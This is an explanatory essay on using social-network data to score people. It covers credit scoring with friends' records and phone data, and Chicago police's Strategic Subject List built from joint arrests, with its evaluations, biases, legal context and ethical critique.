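Friends' records can make a credit score more accurate, because people tend to befriend others whose finances resemble theirs. In *Credit Scoring with Social Network Data*, Wei, Yildirim and colleagues (2016) modelled this gain in accuracy and what happens to it when people know that lenders look at their friends.

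A simplified calculation shows how much friends' records can add. Suppose a credit record measures a person's true creditworthiness with an error whose variance is 1, and the difference between a friend's true creditworthiness and the applicant's also has a variance of 1. A friend's record then measures the applicant's creditworthiness with a variance of 2, so it carries half as much information as the applicant's own record. If the errors are independent, ten friends' records add as much information as five more records of the applicant, making the equivalent of six with the applicant's existing record.

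Wei and colleagues found that people who want better scores may form fewer ties and concentrate on others like themselves. This can make the scores more or less accurate. If the applicant drops the three least similar friends and the variance among the other seven is 0.25, the total rises to 1 + 7/1.25, or 6.6. If only five such friends remain, it falls to 5.

Even when scores become more accurate, the network may break into more separate groups. In the lending example, a majority member who drops their one minority friend raises the average rating among their remaining friends from 690 to 700. The dropped friend loses a majority contact, so the average among that person's friends falls from 640 to 633. Each such choice makes sense for the person making it, and together these choices make the network more segregated.

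In the model, the threat of exclusion can also improve everyone's creditworthiness, because it gives people with poor credit a reason to make an effort. But this assumes that their credit is poor for lack of effort. Someone who misses payments because of low wages or illness may lose friends without being able to do much about it.

### Phone records, lenders and the law

Data on real borrowers suggest that a person's contacts help predict default. Óskarsdóttir, Bravo and colleagues (2020), in *The Value of Big Data for Credit Scoring*, combined phone-call records with bank data on credit card applicants. They built a network of who called whom and spread scores outward from people who had already defaulted. Adding the call data to traditional data significantly improved predictions, and the most profitable model used only data on calling behaviour.

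Call records also show how much people use their phones, so it is unclear from this result how much of the improvement comes from their contacts. A bank can also observe default only among people it gave a card, so the method may work less well for those the bank would have turned away, who are the people the method is supposed to help.

Lenders rarely publish what goes into their scores, so it is hard to establish how they use such data today. Wei and colleagues described it as a growing practice in 2016. Since 2023, Google has barred personal-loan apps in its Play store from reading users' contact lists. The European Union's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, prohibits using social networks as an outside source for assessing a consumer's creditworthiness. It is less clear whether that covers a phone company's call records.

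In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, religion and several other attributes. It also requires them to give specific reasons for a refusal, so a lender that rejected an applicant because of their friends would have to say so. A harder case is a score that never uses race but disadvantages one group because its members' friends have worse credit. Federal rules have long allowed challenges to such effects, but in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes those rules, proposed to stop allowing them.

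### Gunshot victims in networks of joint arrests

Police departments hold a different kind of network data. When Chicago police arrest several people in one incident, the record lists all of them. According to Governing, the sociologist Andrew Papachristos built networks from these records and from the cards that officers fill in after stopping people. He assumed that people arrested or stopped together knew each other.

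Gunshot victims were heavily concentrated in these networks. According to Legally Sociable's *Analysis of the non-fatal gunshot social network in Chicago*, a blog post about his research, the networks of joint arrests covered 40% of the people arrested between 2006 and 2010 but contained 70% of the city's shootings. The gunshot victimisation rate was 740.5 per 100,000 people in the networks, compared with 62.1 in the whole city.

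That comparison partly reflects the danger faced by anyone with an arrest record. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) allows a closer comparison, among people who all had arrest records. Over a year from March 2013, about 0.36% of those whose joint arrests linked them to an earlier homicide victim became homicide victims themselves, about twelve times the 0.03% rate among the others.

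In slides published by the National Network for Safe Communities, the researcher Ben Green compares gun violence to a disease that spreads through personal contact rather than through the air. But people arrested together may live in the same dangerous area or have the same enemies, so influence is as hard to separate from similarity here as elsewhere.

### Which versions of the list used contacts

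The Chicago Police Department began using models of this kind in 2012. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) lists six models, all built by a team at the Illinois Institute of Technology. The first five were versions of the Strategic Subject List, and the sixth was the Crime and Victimization Risk Model.

Version 1 relied entirely on contacts. It counted how often a person had been arrested with someone who later became a homicide victim, and how often with someone who had been arrested with a later victim. It covered five years and gave recent arrests more weight. Each extra link raised the estimated risk by more than the last, and for some people the estimate reached thousands of times the general public's risk. The designers considered such figures unstable and capped the score at "500+".

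Accounts of the later versions conflict. The inspector general found that training material for version 3 listed joint arrests with people involved in shootings as an input, but that the material was out of date by version 5. The City of Chicago's *Strategic Subject List*, the published version 5 data, lists eight attributes, none of them about contacts. Posadas (2017), in *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?*, concluded that the department had apparently stopped using the network.

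Miles Wernick, who designed the model, gave South Side Weekly a different account in 2017. He said the program first scored people on their own records and then adjusted the scores of people who had been arrested together. One teenager in the published data had the maximum score of 500, although he had never been shot or arrested for violence or a gun offence. Wernick looked up the case and found that a relatively high number of the people arrested with the teenager had been involved in shootings.

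Hollywood, in *Person-Based Predictive Policing*, describes a similar adjustment in version 6, which gave similar scores to people with many joint arrests. The accounts are compatible if joint arrests were no longer a listed attribute but still affected scores through this second step. If so, versions 1, 3, 5 and 6 all used contacts in some way. It is unclear from the evidence whether versions 2 and 4 did.

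Wernick's reason for the adjustment resembles the lender's reason for looking at friends. If two men socialize with the same people and one has been shot twice and the other once, the difference may be luck, so each man's record is evidence about the other's risk. The adjustment probably changed little for most people, since Posadas found that age alone accounted for about 89% of the variation in scores. But the teenager's case shows that it could be decisive for a few people, which nobody could have discovered from the published data.

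### What the 2013 pilot achieved

In March 2013 the department gave its district commanders a list of 426 people with high version 1 scores. Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation RAND followed the people on the list for a year. Staff had reviewed the scores and left some high-risk people off the list, so the researchers had a comparison group. They started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim, and weighted them to resemble the people on the list in age, race, arrest history, links and score. They then adjusted for the remaining differences.

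Being on the list had no detectable effect on a person's chance of being shot. The odds for people on the list were 0.80 times those of the comparison group, but the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.37 to 1.75, so the study could not rule out a large benefit or a large harm. Homicides in the city fell after the list appeared, but the decline had begun months earlier.

There was little reason to expect the list to help. Commanders received almost no guidance on what to do with it, and more than two thirds of the presentations the researchers observed at police management meetings did not mention it. Most districts simply told officers to make contact with the people on it. The list contained only three of the year's 405 homicide victims. Even if police had used it to save all three, the city's total would have fallen by less than 1%.

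People on the list were, however, more likely to be arrested for a shooting, with odds 2.88 times those of the matched comparison group. This estimate rests on nine arrests among people on the list and five in the matched group, and its 95% interval runs from about 1.2 to 6.7. Extra contact with the police explained little of the difference. The department told the researchers that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. If so, officers were using a list of likely victims to find suspects. Nine arrests are too few to tell whether the list might have helped solve crimes that would otherwise have gone unsolved or whether the arrests might reflect suspicion that the list created.

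Later versions of the list predicted better, according to their designers. The Chicago Police Department estimated that someone in the top tier of version 6 had a 27–35% chance of becoming a victim or an arrestee in a shooting or homicide within 18 months. But that outcome includes arrests, which depend on what the police do as well as on what the person does.

### A joint arrest also records police activity

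The same problem affects the ties, which are recorded only when police arrest two people together. The Marshall Project's *The War on Gun Violence Has Failed* (2023) reports that gun arrests in Chicago often begin with a stop for something like tinted windows or a missing licence plate. Arresting two friends in such a car adds a tie to the data, so friends in a district with few stops are less likely to be recorded than equally close friends in a district with many.

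Differences in policing affect the number of recorded indirect contacts more than the number of direct ones. Imagine two districts where everyone has ten associates and the same share of people become homicide victims. Police have arrested 10% of the pairs of associates together in one district and 20% in the other. If these arrests are independent and associates' circles do not overlap, the average person has one recorded direct contact in the first district and two in the second. The average number of recorded contacts two steps away is 0.9 in the first and 3.6 in the second. The more heavily policed district therefore has twice as many recorded direct links to victims and four times as many indirect ones, so Version 1 would have given its residents higher scores even though they are in no greater danger.

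The number of ties also depends on how police make arrests. Five arrests of two people each create five ties, whereas one raid that leads to ten arrests creates 45, because every pair gets a tie. The ties remain even if prosecutors drop the charges.

A score can then affect the data used to compute later scores. In the pilot, people on the list had about 1.5 times the odds of having at least one police contact card in the following year. Saunders and colleagues found no significant rise in arrests overall, so the evidence that scores feed back into later scores is incomplete. But if a department added contact cards to its network, as Papachristos did in his research, the extra police contacts would directly add ties.

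### Who had a score and who could see it

Of the 426 people in the pilot, 77% were black, compared with about a third of the city's residents. Among the 17,754 other people with a link to a victim, 77.5% were black. The list's racial make-up therefore reflected the network the department drew it from, and choosing the high scorers changed it little.

Later versions scored everyone whom police had arrested in the previous four years, almost 400,000 people by 2018. Chicago magazine calculated that 56% of the city's black men aged 20 to 29 had a score. That figure shows how many of them police had arrested, not how many had a high predicted risk of committing or suffering violence. But the department said people came to its notice at a score of 250, and Posadas found that 72% of the people in the published data scored above that.

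Wernick said he had tested the scores and found that people with the same risk got the same score regardless of race. Such a test cannot detect bias in the outcome the model predicts. If police are more likely to arrest black suspects for shootings than equally guilty white ones, a model that predicts those arrests accurately will pass the test and repeat the bias.

The inspector general's 2020 review found serious faults in how the department ran the programme:

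- The department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019.
- The models treated arrests as evidence of guilt even when no conviction followed.
- All police personnel could see the scores, and some reached the sheriff's office, the mayor's office and prosecutors.
- One district commander thought that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates. The department's own data confirmed 16.3% as members.

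The department said on its website that the model was used in enforcement decisions "under no circumstance", but its orders allowed commanders to consider scores when choosing people for tougher prosecution. People who received a warning visit because of their score could also face harsher charges if police arrested them again. The department ended the programme in November 2019. In slides from 2024, Hollywood described the operational presence of systems that predict individuals' involvement in crime as "near zero".

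### Judging people by association

The case for scoring people by their contacts is strongest when nothing else is known about them. INFORMS's *No credit history?* (2016) reports that hundreds of millions of people lack access to credit because their financial histories are missing or inadequate. If a lender would refuse these applicants anyway, checking their friends can only help them. The digital-rights group EDRi questioned whether having friends with bad credit is a valid reason to consider someone a bad risk. For prediction it often is, because friends tend to be alike.

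The better objection is that borrowers cannot control whether their friends repay. All credit scoring judges people partly by how others with similar records behaved, but borrowers can improve their own records by paying on time. If a friend doesn't pay, they can only drop that friend, as Wei and colleagues predicted. A lender could count friends only in an applicant's favour, so that nobody with an adequate record of their own lost a loan because of them. Applicants who needed the extra help would still have a reason to drop poorer friends.

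People linked by joint arrests have even less control, because they cannot undo an old arrest. Under version 1, a person's score could rise because someone else had been killed. That may be a good reason to offer the person protection or support, since the danger may be real, but it is a poor reason for harsher charges, because the person has done nothing new.

How much error is acceptable depends on how the score is used. *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2022) used police records on almost 644,000 people to predict who would be shot, an outcome that depends much less on police decisions than arrest does. Of the 500 people at highest predicted risk, almost 13% were shot within 18 months, and more than 430 were not. If the city offered all 500 a job or counselling, the people who were never going to be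 shot might still find the help useful, but if police stopped and searched all 500, those same people would be searched because of a danger that never materialised.

Chicago used the same scores for both purposes. In 2016 its outreach programme attempted 1,024 visits and completed 558. Twenty-six people attended a meeting where social workers and others offered support. Papachristos, whom Posadas quotes, argued that the department had to choose between treating the people on its list as offenders and treating them as potential victims. He saw the promise of such data in public health. Wernick also wanted a later version to guide social services without police involvement.

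Even if someone else made the visits, the police would still influence who gets one, because the department scored only people it had arrested. A gunshot victim with no arrest record had no score. In the pilot year, 21% of Chicago's homicide victims had no criminal record, and a programme that relied on the list would not have reached them.
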